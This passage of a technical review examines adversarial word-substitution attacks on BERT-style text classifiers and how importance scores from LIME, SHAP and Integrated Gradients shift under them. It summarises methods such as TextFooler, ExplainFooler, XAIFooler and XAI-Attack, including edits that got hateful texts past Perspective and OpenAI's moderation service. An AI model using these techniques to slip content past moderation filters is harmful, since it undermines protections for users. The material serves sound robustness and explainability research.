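The results suggest that the explained label did switch. If it had been "positive" throughout, LIME's correlation of −0.54 would mean that replacing a few words typically reversed the order of most word pairs. Attention can change the scores of unedited words, but such a thorough reversal would be surprising, especially since the sizes of the gradients kept much the same order. It would be even more surprising in the attack on names and numbers, where LIME's correlation is −0.62 and the gradient's is 0.86. Changing a name while leaving most of the model's processing intact would produce both correlations if the signs of LIME's scores reversed with the label, although this attack caused so few flips that the evidence is weak.

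The news results fit the same explanation. With four labels, a word that counts for "sports" does not count equally against each of the other three, so switching labels should only partly reverse the ranking. The signed methods do have lower distances on AG News, at 0.56 to 0.66 for the word-level attack, excluding the incomplete version of Integrated Gradients. If the library had used its default, it would have explained the "sports" label for every story, even when neither the old nor the new label was "sports", and distances above 0.5 would be hard to explain.

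If the labels did switch, a simple calculation shows what the two-label results would look like without the switch. Reversing one set of scores changes the correlation from $\tau$ to $-\tau$, and therefore the distance from $d$ to $1 - d$. For DistilBERT on SST-2, the distances would be as follows:

| Method | Reported | With one fixed label |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| SHAP | 0.76 | 0.24 |
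| Integrated Gradients × input | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| Gradient × input | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| Gradient | 0.18 | 0.18 |

The large gap between the gradient and the other methods almost disappears. These figures are approximate, because ferret's gradient methods explain a label's logit, and the logits of two labels may not be exact opposites. The figures also rest on an assumption about the study, which only a rerun with a fixed label could confirm. Until then, it would be premature to conclude from LIME's 0.77 that the model's reasoning changed a lot, or from the gradient's 0.18 that gradients fail to reflect the model.

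### Word by word in real texts

An average distance does not show which words gained or lost importance, and the evidence on that consists of a few individual texts. Devabhakthini and colleagues attacked ten film reviews and discussed the LIME scores for one, a positive review that includes the words "so clever you want to hate it" and ends with "he somehow pulls it off". Before the attack, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet (a third transformer) all relied on "clever" and "pulls" for the positive label, while "hate" and "but" counted against it.

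After the attack, RoBERTa's probability for the positive label fell from 94% to 39%. The highest-scoring word was now "withdraws" at 0.26, apparently the replacement for "pulls", followed by "it" at 0.20, "to" at 0.18, "want" at 0.14 and "that" at 0.11. LIME lists the ten words with the largest scores, so function words such as "it" and "to", which don't describe a film's quality, can make the list once the strongest opinion words are gone. Their presence therefore doesn't establish that the attack distracted the model. "Withdraws it off" is also not English, so the edit may have disturbed how the model processes the surrounding words. Devabhakthini and colleagues report no repeated LIME runs, which would show how much of the change is sampling noise. Their figures are also not entirely consistent, since XLNet's probability for the original review is 91% in one table and 85% in another.

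In *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier*, Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2020) compare how 21 classifiers respond to the same edits. Their example is a news story that begins "Storage, servers bruise HP earnings update". They scored each original word by how far the correct label's log probability fell when they replaced the word with an unknown-word symbol. Most of the models relied mainly on "Storage", "servers" and "HP". They then replaced "Storage" with each of eight synonyms, and "depot" had the largest effect on most models. In one older network that reads whole words, "depot" lowered the log probability by 6.38, which divides the probability by about 590. In BERT and two related models, the log probability fell by at most 0.01.

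Yuan and colleagues explain the difference by noting that the BERT family spreads importance over more words, so replacing one word removes only a small part of the support for a label. A flip would then have to come from several smaller changes, which would also make the importance shift harder to see in a list of top words. However, the heat maps cover only one story, and for BERT they show an edit that failed to flip the label.

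Hate-speech detectors are a third case. In *HATEBENCH*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran TextFooler on 120 hateful texts written by language models and flipped 96.6% to 97.5% of the labels of three detectors: Google's Perspective, OpenAI's moderation service and the open-source TweetHate. They then compared word scores before and after the attack, using the PWWS scoring method, so a word scores high only if it affects the detector's output and has an effective substitute. They rescaled the effects of replacing words with the unknown-word symbol so that these sum to 1 within a text.

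Shen and colleagues describe a clear trend in which the attack tended to replace negative words and words for identity groups, and these positions lost importance after the edit. They computed scores for every text but show only one pair and do not report the average fall. Because the scores are rescaled, a fall in one word's share also automatically raises the shares of others.

The same pattern appears in the toy example and the film review, where the edits replace high-scoring words with words that score lower or support the other label. Much of this happens because attacks such as TextFooler change high-scoring words first, and the substitutes are likely to support the old label less. To show that a fall in importance is specific to label flips, researchers would have to compare successful edits with failed edits to equally important words, which none of these three studies does.

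In one variation, Shen and colleagues prevented TextFooler from changing any word that referred to an identity group. It still flipped 85.2% of the labels from Perspective, 95.5% from OpenAI's service and 95.2% from TweetHate. Annotators judged 95% to 100% of a sample of the edited texts to be as hateful as the originals, compared with 73% to 93% without the restriction. Most of the flips therefore did not require replacing the identity words, even though those words were among the most influential in the detectors' decisions.

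## Can importance scores move when the label stays the same?

Importance scores can move when the label stays the same, even in the toy model. Replacing "clever" with "smart" lowers the weight in that position from 2.0 to 1.5, but the label stays positive. Some attacks search for edits that keep the prediction the same while changing its explanation as much as possible, which could mislead a doctor or content moderator who relies on the highlighted words.

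The two kinds of attack have opposite conditions on the label:

$$\text{label attack:} \quad \text{find } x' \text{ with } f(x') \ne f(x) \text{ and } S(x, x') \ge \theta$$

$$\text{explanation attack:} \quad \max_{x'} D\big(A(x), A(x')\big) \text{ with } f(x') = f(x) \text{ and } S(x, x') \ge \theta$$

Here $A(x)$ is the list of importance scores for the text $x$, and $D$ is a distance between two such lists. Both explanations refer to the same label, so a switch in the predicted label cannot cause the scores to reverse sign.

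A label attack succeeds when the label flips, but Burger and Walter (2025) point out in *Improving Stability Estimates in Adversarial Explainable AI through Alternate Search Methods* that an explanation attack has no such endpoint, because someone has to decide how much the explanation must change. Success rates therefore depend on the chosen threshold, and many papers report average correlations instead.

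### Searching for a different explanation

Sinha, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing*, adapted TextFooler into an attack called ExplainFooler. It ranks words and finds synonyms in much the same way, but it discards any edit that flips the label and keeps the remaining edit that changes the importance scores the most. One measure of this change was the L2 norm, or length, of the difference between the scores before and after the edit.

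The table shows the average rank correlation between Integrated Gradients scores before and after the edits, for film-review sentences from SST-2. "Random" means the edits use a randomly chosen candidate instead of the most damaging one. The third model is a BERT that Sinha and colleagues trained on TextFooler's adversarial examples.

| Words changed | DistilBERT, attack | DistilBERT, random | RoBERTa, attack | RoBERTa, random | Hardened BERT, attack | Hardened BERT, random |
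|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| 10–20% | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| 40–50% | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.14 | 0.36 |

Sinha and colleagues report that rank correlation drops by over 20% when less than 10% of the words change. But more than half of the drop in the first row also occurs with random candidates, so much of it does not depend on an adversary. The effect was smaller for DistilBERT on news, where the correlation was 0.81 under attack and 0.86 with random candidates. The LIME results are less certain. For SST-2, the paper's table of rank correlations is identical to its table of overlap between the top halves of the lists, so at least one of them must be wrong.

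Ivankay and colleagues ran a broader test with TextExplanationFooler, an attack that ranks words by how much masking each one changes the explanation, rather than the prediction, and then tries 15 synonyms per word. They applied it to six types of classifier on five datasets, with gradients, Integrated Gradients and attention weights as the explanations. In every combination, the attack lowered the correlation between the old and new scores more than random edits did. In one positive film review, replacing "excitement" with "arousal" and "power" with "wattage" lowered the correlation between the old and new Integrated Gradients scores to below 0.2, while the label's probability stayed at 99%.

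The choice of synonym mattered more than the choice of which word to replace, as it often does in label attacks. When Ivankay and colleagues randomized the order in which the attack replaced words, it became slightly weaker, but when they randomized the synonyms, it did little better than fully random edits. They also turned the most frequent replacements into a fixed list that works without querying the target model. For film reviews, this list replaces "good" with "decent" and "movie" with "cinematographic". The first swap weakens the praise, and the second replaces a noun with an adjective, so some of the shift in importance scores may be a reasonable response to changed meaning or broken grammar.

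In *Robustness of Explanation Methods for NLP Models*, Atmakuri, Chheda and colleagues (2022) compared four types of edit on the 872 validation sentences of SST-2, using Integrated Gradients to compute importance scores for RoBERTa. An edit succeeded if the label stayed the same but the similarity between the original and new scores fell below a threshold. Synonym substitutions succeeded on 67.1% of the sentences, changing 1.6 words on average. Misspellings succeeded on 86.0%, changes of inflection on 39.5%, and deletions of the least important words on 32.1%.

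### Dividing by the size of the edit

None of these measures takes account of how much the text itself changed. An edit that turns a sentence into nonsense can score as well as one that replaces a word with a close synonym. Ivankay, Rigotti and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating the Adversarial Robustness of Attributions in Text with Transformers*, therefore divide the change in the explanation by the change in the text:

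$$k(x) = \max_{x'} \frac{D\big(A(x), A(x')\big)}{d_s(x, x')} \quad \text{with } f(x') = f(x)$$

The measure $k$ is based on the Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast a function's output can change relative to its input. The maximum is taken over edited texts close to $x$, and the average of $k$ over a dataset describes a model and an attribution method together. A high value means that small edits can cause large changes in the explanation. $D$ is the correlation converted to a distance between 0 and 1. $d_s$ is either the distance between sentence vectors or the relative increase in perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts the text.

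Their attack, TransformerExplanationAttack, takes its replacements from a masked language model. In one example it changed "press the delete key" to "hit the delete key". The label stayed negative, but the correlation of the scores fell to −0.05, a distance of 0.525. With a sentence similarity of 0.98, the text distance is 0.02 and $k$ is about 26, or 30 before rounding. TextExplanationFooler changed the same sentence to "newspaper the delete key", which gave a correlation of 0.6, a similarity of 0.8 and a $k$ of only 1.1. (These published values use one minus the similarity as the text distance. The paper's formula halves that distance, which would double every $k$.)

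Across all edit sizes, the newer attack mostly found $k$ values 30% to 50% higher than TextExplanationFooler's when sentence vectors measured text distance, and 50% to 150% higher when perplexity did. The larger advantage on perplexity is unsurprising, since a masked language model proposes words to which another language model is likely to assign high probability.

Small errors in the denominator can change $k$ a lot. If the similarity in the "delete key" example were 0.99 instead of 0.98, $k$ would double, and sentence encoders are not that precise. In another of the paper's examples, the attack changed "ben vs. the streak" to "ben vs. the steelers" in a story about the Pittsburgh quarterback Ben Roethlisberger. The new headline sets him against his own team, but the similarity is 0.97 and $k$ is 14.9. Because $k$ is a maximum, taking it tends to select edits whose change in meaning the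 encoder underestimates.

### How much LIME moves on an unchanged text

LIME's scores vary even on an unchanged text because it samples at random. *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026) notes that the method remains popular despite this well-documented instability. *Are Your Explanations Reliable?* measured the instability by varying the number of altered copies of the text from 1,000 to 7,000 and comparing the explanations with those from the default 5,000. The average similarity was 84.0% for descriptions of symptoms, 82.0% for short Twitter posts and 71.5% for long film reviews. Explanations were especially unstable with few copies, which casts doubt on Sinha and colleagues' LIME results because they used only 500.

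The paper then presents XAIFooler, an attack that avoids the most important words and edits the others. It changes at most 10% of the words, or three in a short text. In one description of symptoms, it replaced "gets" with "becomes" and "regularly" with "consistently". The diagnosis stayed the same, but "joint", from "joint pain", fell from third to eleventh place in the explanation.

The paper compares XAIFooler with random edits and LIME's own instability. The table shows the share of top-ranked words that stayed at the top for DistilBERT.

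| Texts | No edit | Random edits | XAIFooler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (top 5 words) | 83% | 84% | 75% |
| Symptom descriptions (top 3) | 88% | 85% | 73% |
| Twitter posts (top 2) | 89% | 72% | 71% |

For the film reviews, random edits replaced no more of the top words than LIME's own noise did. XAIFooler replaced 25% of them, but 17% would have changed without any edit. For the Twitter posts, both kinds of edits replaced clearly more top words than noise did, but XAIFooler replaced only slightly more than random edits did.

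To isolate the noise, an analyst can run LIME many times on the original text and many times on the edited one. Let $\overline{D}(X, X')$ be the average distance between an explanation of the original and an explanation of the edited text. Let $\overline{D}(X, X)$ and $\overline{D}(X', X')$ be the average distances between runs on the same text. The movement due to the edit is then

$$\Delta = \overline{D}(X, X') - \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\overline{D}(X, X) + \overline{D}(X', X')\right]$$

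Suppose the average distance between the scores from two runs is 0.30 when the runs use different texts, 0.20 when both use the original, and 0.22 when both use the edited text. The average distance within a text is then 0.21, so the edit accounts for 0.30 − 0.21 = 0.09, whereas comparing a single run on each text would give 0.30 on average. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) addresses a similar problem with the energy distance, which is twice the difference calculated here. It samples 40 responses to a prompt and 40 to an edited version, then subtracts the variation within each group to find the effect of the edit.

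The repeated LIME runs should use fresh random samples after the attack has finished, because an attack that tries hundreds of edits with one LIME run each will tend to pick edits whose scores differed unusually by chance. Deletion scores and Integrated Gradients do not need repeated runs, since they give the same result every time for a fixed model and fixed settings.

The choice of distance measure can also make explanations look unstable. Burger and colleagues attacked LIME explanations of symptom descriptions and counted an attack as successful when the similarity fell to 50%. The success rate was 100% with their version of Kendall's measure, 98% with the Jaccard index and 24% with rank-biased overlap at $p = 0.5$. When they gave partial credit for synonyms, the rate fell to 8% for Jaccard and stayed at 24% for rank-biased overlap. Most of the successes under Jaccard therefore came from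 counting a synonym as an unrelated word.

Even a large measured change may leave the most important word the same. In one example, the edits continued until the similarity fell to 30%, turning "pain relievers" into "agony relievers" and "I have tried" into "I ai strived". "Headaches" was still the top word by a wide margin, with a score of 3.06, up from 2.80 in the original.

### Split words and repeated words

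Scores can also move when the tokenizer splits a replacement into more pieces than the original word. Sinha and colleagues considered averaging the pieces' scores but chose the score with the largest absolute value, because scores with opposite signs can offset each other in an average. For the earlier example of "unwatchable", their rule gives −0.25, which lies between the average and the sum.

Atmakuri and colleagues averaged the scores of a word's pieces, at least for deletions. This could help explain why misspellings were so effective. Their attack misspelled the word with the highest score, for example changing "astounding" to "astoumding", and tokenizers tend to split unfamiliar spellings. If a score of 0.6 is spread evenly over three pieces, averaging reduces the word's score to 0.2 even though the total has not changed. Comparing replacements that have as many pieces as the original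 with those that have more would show how large this effect is.

LIME has a related problem with repeated words. *Are Your Explanations Reliable?* describes LIME as removing every occurrence of a word at once, so all occurrences share one score. XAIFooler changed "think" to "thinking" in a post that already contained "thinking", and "thinking" rose from fifth to first place. LIME was now measuring the effect of removing two words instead of one, which may explain part of the rise.

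### The objection that the model's reasoning really changed

After accounting for sampling noise, distance measures and tokenization, some of the movement in importance scores still comes from the new wording. Papers on explanation attacks usually treat this movement as a fault of the attribution method. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, argue that the method may not be at fault, because the model may have reached the same label in a different way, in which case a faithful method should give different scores. The same label is weak evidence of the same reasoning, since with two labels even random guesses match half the time.

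To show that this can happen, Ju and colleagues trained a two-part model whose reasoning they could observe without an attribution method. An extractor selects 20% of the words in a sentence, and a classifier assigns the label from those words alone. The model labeled 85.6% of SST-2 sentences correctly. They then used a version of TextFooler to find edits that kept the label but changed the selected words as much as possible, counting synonyms as identical.

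When the attack could change 10% of the words, 31.8% of the sentences had an edited version in which the extractor chose none of the same words. When it could change 20%, the share was 50.5%. In these cases, the classifier based the same label on entirely different words. The selections also changed on MNLI's sentence pairs, but less.

The experiment shows that a model's reasoning can change while the label stays the same, but not that this usually happens in an ordinary classifier. The extractor has to leave out four fifths of the words, so if two words are almost equally useful, a small edit can make it switch from one to the other, whereas a normal BERT can use both. The attack also searched for the most extreme cases.

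The paper describes two other traps in deciding which attribution method is best. One is using human judgment as the standard. Ju and colleagues trained BERT to answer multiple-choice questions about a passage. When they then removed the questions, the model kept its original answer in 64.0% of cases. An explanation that left out the question would look absurd to a person but could still describe this model correctly.

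The other problem is with erasure tests, like those Manna and Sett ran. Removing words and measuring the fall in probability is itself an attribution method. If the test deletes one word at a time, it computes the deletion score, so it will favor methods that resemble deletion. Ju and colleagues demonstrated this with BERT on SST-2, using deletion and two other methods, Marg and HEDGE. Marg averages the classifier's output over words that BERT proposes in place of the removed word. HEDGE keeps a span of words and replaces the rest with padding, a meaningless filler token. The table shows each method's scores under three versions of the test, where higher is better.

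| Erasure in the test | Deletion | Marg | HEDGE | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the important words | 0.541 | 0.477 | 0.466 | Deletion |
| Replace them with BERT's proposals | 0.378 | 0.391 | 0.324 | Marg |
| Pad the unimportant words | 0.935 | 0.928 | 0.978 | HEDGE |

Each method scores best on the test that works most like it does. After HEDGE came last on the other tests, Ju and colleagues designed the third to favor it, to show how easily a researcher can choose which method scores best.

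### Telling the two explanations apart

For deletion scores, Ju and colleagues' objection holds in a precise sense. If word $i$ is in both texts, its importance shift is

$$d_i(x') - d_i(x) = \big[p_y(x') - p_y(x)\big] - \big[p_y(x'_{\setminus i}) - p_y(x_{\setminus i})\big]$$

If the edit leaves the probability of the label unchanged, the first bracket is zero. Any shift then comes from the second bracket, which compares the model's outputs for the two texts with word $i$ missing. Such a shift reflects a real difference in the model's behavior. The dispute is over whether behavior on incomplete sentences should count as part of the reasoning behind the label.

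The best reply to Ju and colleagues is that a real change in the model can be tiny while the change in the scores is huge. Take the function $f = \max(x_1, x_2)$, and suppose an edit changes the inputs from (1.00, 0.99) to (0.99, 1.00). The output is 1.00 both times. With a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients gives scores of (1, 0) before the edit and (0, 1) after it, while SHAP gives (0.505, 0.495) and then (0.495, 0.505). Both methods describe the function correctly by their own rules, but a reader who saw only the Integrated Gradients scores would conclude that the inputs had swapped importance. Sarpong and Commey describe the same effect in networks built from ReLUs, units that output zero for negative inputs. The output of such a network changes smoothly along straight segments, but its gradient jumps where they meet.

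Readers usually expect an explanation to hold when the wording changes slightly. If it does not, the explanation is less useful, whether the attribution method or the model is at fault. This is a reason to be cautious about explanations, but it does not show that the attribution method is unfaithful.

Tang, Chen and Ji (2022), in *Identifying the Source of Vulnerability in Explanation Discrepancy*, tried to separate the two causes by slightly changing the model's output probabilities while keeping the text the same. LIME and two versions of SHAP gave nearly the same explanations as before, so Tang and colleagues suggest that the models may be the main source of the instability. The result only partly supports Ju and colleagues. It shows that LIME and these versions of SHAP do not magnify small errors in the probabilities, but it provides little evidence about Integrated Gradients, which depends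 on gradients.

Ju and colleagues recommend testing attribution methods on models that are harder to fool and excluding low-confidence predictions. In an example from Sinha and colleagues, three edits turned "a sometimes tedious film" into "a occasionally exasperating flick" and lowered the probability of the negative label from 98% to 57%. The model had almost changed its prediction, even though the label stayed the same. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, likewise criticize existing tests for largely ignoring differences in the model's outputs, and propose a stricter definition of similar inputs. However, changes in confidence cannot fully explain why importance scores shift, since the probability stayed at 99% in the "arousal" and "wattage" example.

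The evidence on harder-to-fool models is unclear. Sinha and colleagues found that importance scores moved more for the BERT trained on adversarial examples than for the other two models. But they did not test an ordinary BERT for comparison, so the training may not be what caused the difference.

A more direct test would reverse the extractor experiment by looking for edits that leave the selected words and the output probability unchanged, then checking whether an attribution method's scores for the classifier still move. If they did, the cause could not be a change in which words the model used. For ordinary classifiers, researchers could test whether the new scores predict how the output changes when words are replaced. In one of Burger and Walter's examples, replacing "play" with "toy" in "i play tennis" moved "tennis" from seventh place to first. If the model now relies more on "tennis",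 replacing that word should change the output more in the edited text than in the original. If replacing it makes no difference, the attribution method is more likely to have caused the shift. The test should use several kinds of replacement, since a single kind could favor the attribution method that most resembles it.

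## What do the shifts show about what a model relies on?

Researchers who treat an importance shift as evidence about a model usually reason as follows:

1. The edit kept the meaning of the text.
2. The prediction changed.
3. The model must therefore have used something other than the meaning.
4. The words whose importance scores moved show what it used.

Human ratings suggest that step 1 fails for many edits. It can still hold in a weaker form, because the argument only requires the correct label to stay the same.

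Step 2 holds only if the output changes substantially. If the classifier was almost undecided before the edit, many other edits would also have flipped the label, so the flip reveals little about any one word. If steps 1 and 2 hold, step 3 follows, because a model that used only the meaning would treat both texts alike. This conclusion is modest, though, because a model can rely mostly on meaning and still give two synonyms different weights, as the toy model does with "clever" and "ingenious".

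Step 4 needs an attribution method that reflects the model, scores for the same label before and after the edit, and a shift larger than sampling noise would produce. Even then, the scores may add little. If an edit changes a single word, an analyst already knows that it caused any change in the model's output, but not why it had that effect.

### What the edited word's own score adds

For deletion scores, the shift at a single edited word is just the change in probability. Deleting "ingenious" from the edited text leaves the same words as deleting "clever" from the original, so a term cancels:

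$$d_i(x') - d_i(x) = \big[p_y(x') - p_y(x_{\setminus i})\big] - \big[p_y(x) - p_y(x_{\setminus i})\big] = p_y(x') - p_y(x)$$

In the toy model, the deletion score falls from 0.454 to 0.055 and the positive probability from 0.668 to 0.269, both by 0.399. Any single-word edit that lowers the label's probability lowers the deletion score at that position by the same amount, so the drop in importance adds no evidence beyond the drop in probability.

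The two scores are more useful when kept separate, because they show how much of the fall comes from losing the old word and how much from gaining the new one. In the toy example, removing "clever" causes a drop of 0.454 and adding "ingenious" reverses 0.055 of it, so the flip comes entirely from the loss of "clever". If an edit replaced "film" with "dreadful", the fall would come from the new word instead.

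*Robust Infidelity* (Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz, 2023) describes a BERT classifier that labeled a story about a recall vote in Venezuela as world news. When an attack changed "vote" to "election", the classifier labeled the story as business. It did the same when a marker for unknown words replaced "vote". Losing "vote" was therefore enough to change the label, and putting "election" in its place did not prevent the change.

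### The selection effect

Because attacks such as TextFooler start with the highest-scoring words, high scores on the replaced words only confirm that the attack works as designed.

The attack selects again when it chooses a replacement. Suppose a word has 50 candidate synonyms whose weights vary randomly around the word's own weight, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The average synonym has the same weight as the original, but the lowest of the 50 will typically weigh about 1.1 less. An attack that picks the most damaging candidate will therefore find a large drop even though the model doesn't generally give the original word more weight than its synonyms.

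A control would address both problems. For each edit that flips a label, the researcher would find an equally important word in a text with similar starting confidence and replace it with a synonym that does not flip the label. The importance scores before and after each edit would have to be computed for the original label. The comparison should focus on the unedited words, since a larger fall in the edited word's score follows almost automatically from the flip. If the unedited words' scores shifted just as much in the control texts, those shifts would not help explain why the label flipped.

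No published study seems to have run this control on a text classifier. The nearest result concerns models that grade essays. *AES Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive* (2021) reports swapping the 10% of words with the highest importance scores, and the 10% with the lowest, for words with similar vectors. The grades changed by only 4.2% on average, although the swaps often changed the meaning. In one set of results, the share of words whose attribution changed was 20.3%, 9.5% and 34% in three models. Words with high importance scores can therefore be replaced, and the scores can shift, without much effect on the output.

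Other comparisons use untouched texts as the baseline. *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* (2025) reports that masking important words disturbs a model's internal representation about twice as much in attacked texts as in untouched ones. But untouched texts contain no replaced words, so the difference could come from word replacement in general rather than from replacements that flip a label.

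When an attack does not use importance scores, the scores give some evidence of what the model relies on. *Did the Model Understand the Question?* (2018) examines 1,000 attempts to mislead a question-answering model by adding a sentence that resembles the question. The attempts failed 63% of the time when the added sentence lacked a noun or adjective that had a high importance score in the question, and 40% of the time otherwise. The scores predicted the outcome, though far from perfectly, and the task was not classification.

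### Three explanations for the same shift

Suppose the analyst has ruled out selection and noise, and the shift from "clever" to "ingenious" is still −1.7. The model may overrate "clever" because it learned the word as a cue for positive reviews, or it may underrate "ingenious" because that word was rare in its training data. Or the edited text as a whole may be so unusual that the model's output is erratic.

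Comparing the weights of more synonyms helps to show whether the model overrates the original word or underrates an unfamiliar replacement. If "smart", "witty" and "inventive" all have weights near 0.3, the model overrates "clever". If their weights are near 2.0, it underrates "ingenious". In the toy model, "smart" has a weight of 1.5, which suggests the second explanation.

#### Rare replacements

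The best evidence for the unfamiliar-word explanation comes from Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples*. They counted how often the original words and their replacements occurred in the classifier's training data. They compared two published attacks, a genetic algorithm and PWWS, with two simple baselines. Both baselines choose the words to replace at random. One uses a random synonym from WordNet, and the other uses the synonym that changes the classifier's confidence the most.

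The table shows their results for RoBERTa on long film reviews, where its accuracy without an attack is 93.4%. Frequencies are given as natural logarithms, so a difference of 2.5 means the replacement is about 12 times rarer. The last two columns refer to a detector they built on this finding.

| Attack | Frequency of original words | Frequency of replacements | Accuracy under attack | Successful attacks detected | Accuracy after correction |
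|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random word, random synonym | 7.6 | 3.4 | 87.3% | 83.5% | 91.0% |
| Random word, most damaging synonym | 7.6 | 3.6 | 41.5% | 92.0% | 85.9% |
| Genetic algorithm | 6.5 | 3.7 | 47.7% | 81.5% | 80.6% |
| PWWS | 6.9 | 4.4 | 41.0% | 76.4% | 75.4% |

Replacements were much rarer than the originals in every case, even counting only words that occurred in training. But rarity alone does not flip labels. The two baselines have almost the same frequency gap, yet one lowers accuracy by about 6 points and the other by 52. They differ in which synonym they choose. A common word has mostly rarer synonyms, so replacements tend to be rarer whether or not they fool the model.

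The later study of human edits by Mozes and colleagues also suggests that rarity is not the main cause of label flips. If it were, successful edits should have had a larger difference in log frequency than failed ones. With the genetic algorithm, the difference was 1.4 for successful edits and 1.5 for failed ones. With BAE, it was 1.9 and 2.0.

The detector, frequency-guided word substitutions (FGWS), reverses the usual direction of an attack. It replaces each word whose frequency is below a threshold $\delta$ with its most frequent neighbor or synonym, provided that this is more common than the word itself. If $\tilde{x}$ is the resulting text and $y$ the label predicted for $x$, it flags $x$ as adversarial when

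$$p_y(x) - p_y(\tilde{x}) > \gamma$$

Mozes and colleagues set $\gamma$ so that FGWS flagged at most 10% of unedited validation texts. In one example, PWWS changed "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy" to "a impertinent odoriferous and playful romantic comedy", which flipped RoBERTa's label from positive to negative. FGWS restored "smart" and "sweet", and the positive probability returned to 99.9%.

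On the shorter SST-2 reviews, detection rates were lower, between 57.0% and 74.7%. Correcting unedited texts lowered RoBERTa's accuracy by 1.8 points on these reviews and by 0.2 points on the long ones. The detector's success does not prove that rarity caused the flips, because the more common synonym is often the original word, and restoring it would undo the flip whatever the cause. In a preliminary test, limiting replacements to words as frequent as the originals made the attacks much weaker, but it also left fewer candidates, so the test does not show whether rarity was the cause.

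#### Texts unlike the training data

Edits can also produce texts unlike any in the training data, and so can the masking used to compute many importance scores. Crothers and colleagues ranked words by Integrated Gradients and replaced them with unknown-word markers, starting with the most important. In film reviews averaging about 12 tokens, masking two important tokens moved BERT's and RoBERTa's internal representations far from those of ordinary reviews.

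A classifier's outputs can become hard to interpret when markers replace words in its input. The positive probability of "The beautiful images and solemn words" fell from 99.1% to 71.7% as markers replaced "beautiful", "images" and "solemn", then rose to 94.8% when markers also replaced "The" and "and". The word "words" alone, without any markers, had a positive probability of 94.6%. That word has no obvious positive meaning, so the score seems to reflect a default of the model rather than evidence in the text.

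Such defaults differ between models. On a set of Wikipedia comments, BERT and RoBERTa classified toxicity about equally well. When the words were masked one after another, RoBERTa's label never changed for 86% of the comments, while BERT's never changed for 9%. An unchanged label may be correct, since about 91% of the comments are not toxic and removing words from a harmless comment rarely makes it toxic. It does not mean that the importance scores were wrong.

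When BERT classified short film reviews, its label changed after an average of 51% of the tokens were masked in unedited texts, but only 12% in texts that TextFooler had attacked. Crothers and colleagues infer that successful attacks make the prediction depend on a few highly important tokens. Another possible reason is that TextFooler stops as soon as the label changes, so many of its texts may be so close to that point that a small disturbance can change the label back. Comparing attacked texts with unedited ones that the model classifies with equal confidence would show how much this matters.

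### Finding cue words in a model's own mistakes

One way to avoid the selection effect is to look for suspicious words before attacking. *XAI-Attack* (Bayer, Neiczer and colleagues, 2024) starts with ordinary texts that a classifier has mislabeled and uses LIME or SHAP to find the word in each that most strongly supports the wrong label. It then inserts that word into other, correctly labeled texts, usually at the beginning. If the label flips, it keeps the new text as an adversarial example. The method needs only the classifier's labels, not its probabilities.

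Some of the words will be legitimate evidence. "Enjoy" usually indicates a positive review, even though it misleads the classifier in "Hard to say who might enjoy this". An optional filter removes words that flip the predictions for more than 30% of a class, and another removes words that also explain correct predictions.

The experiments used DistilBERT on SST-2 and on four tasks that compare two texts. The table lists some of the words that LIME found for SST-2 and how many training examples of each label contain them.

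| Inserted word | New label | Texts flipped | Negative training examples | Positive training examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| strain | negative | 1,511 | 70 | 36 |
| slaps | negative | 849 | 52 | 23 |
| pedestrian | negative | 778 | 13 | 3 |
| earnest | positive | 397 | 42 | 96 |
| innocence | positive | 346 | 17 | 28 |
| provides | positive | 260 | 3 | 63 |

Bayer and colleagues describe such words as semantically neutral and attribute the flips to their uneven distribution in the training data. This is convincing for "provides", but "pedestrian" is an insult in a film review and "strain" is hardly neutral. The imbalance in the training data also poorly predicts how many texts a word flips. "Provides" flipped the fewest, although 95% of the training examples containing it are positive, while "strain" flipped the most, with examples split 66% to 34%. The classifier probably also uses associations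 from its earlier training on general text.

An isolated word at the start of a review is odd, and oddness alone might flip some labels. The paper reports no comparison with arbitrary words in the same position. But oddness would not easily explain why "strain" changes labels to negative and "earnest" changes them to positive, so the particular word must matter.

Two annotators labeled 100 original and 100 edited texts per task to test whether the edits had preserved the correct labels. For SST-2, their answers matched the given label in 87.9% of the original texts and 75.3% of the edited ones. Some insertions had clearly changed the sentiment. For instance, the added word in "enjoy but it could have been worse" makes a positive label reasonable. For a task on whether one text follows from another, agreement was higher on the edited texts (96.0%) than on the originals (91.5%).

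Many of the flips also carried over to other models trained on the same data. On the edited SST-2 texts, a second DistilBERT classified 19.4% correctly, BERT 34.2% and RoBERTa 61.8%. The cues therefore extend beyond a single training run, though they affect RoBERTa less.

Bayer and colleagues then added the edited texts to the training data, with their original labels, and tested the retrained models on Adversarial GLUE, a set of adversarial examples checked by people. The table shows the models' accuracy without the optional filters, alongside the accuracy of models trained on examples from BAE.

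| Task | No adversarial training | XAI-Attack with LIME | BAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentiment (SST-2) | 32.4% | 46.0% | 44.6% |
| Duplicate questions (QQP) | 55.1% | 78.2% | 74.4% |
| Whether a text follows from another (RTE) | 58.0% | 80.3% | 54.3% |

On sentiment and duplicate-question tasks, BAE produced most of the same improvement without looking for cues in the model's mistakes, so the gain on those tasks is weak evidence that the model had unlearned particular cue words. SHAP gave mixed results and lowered accuracy on two of the six test sets, and the words it found were only weakly related to the labels. The choice of attribution method therefore affects which cues a researcher finds.

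### Trigger words in toxicity classifiers

Toxicity classifiers are well known for giving single words too much weight. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent five million queries to five commercial moderation services and concluded in *Lost in Moderation* that the services often rely on group terms such as "black" to predict hate speech.

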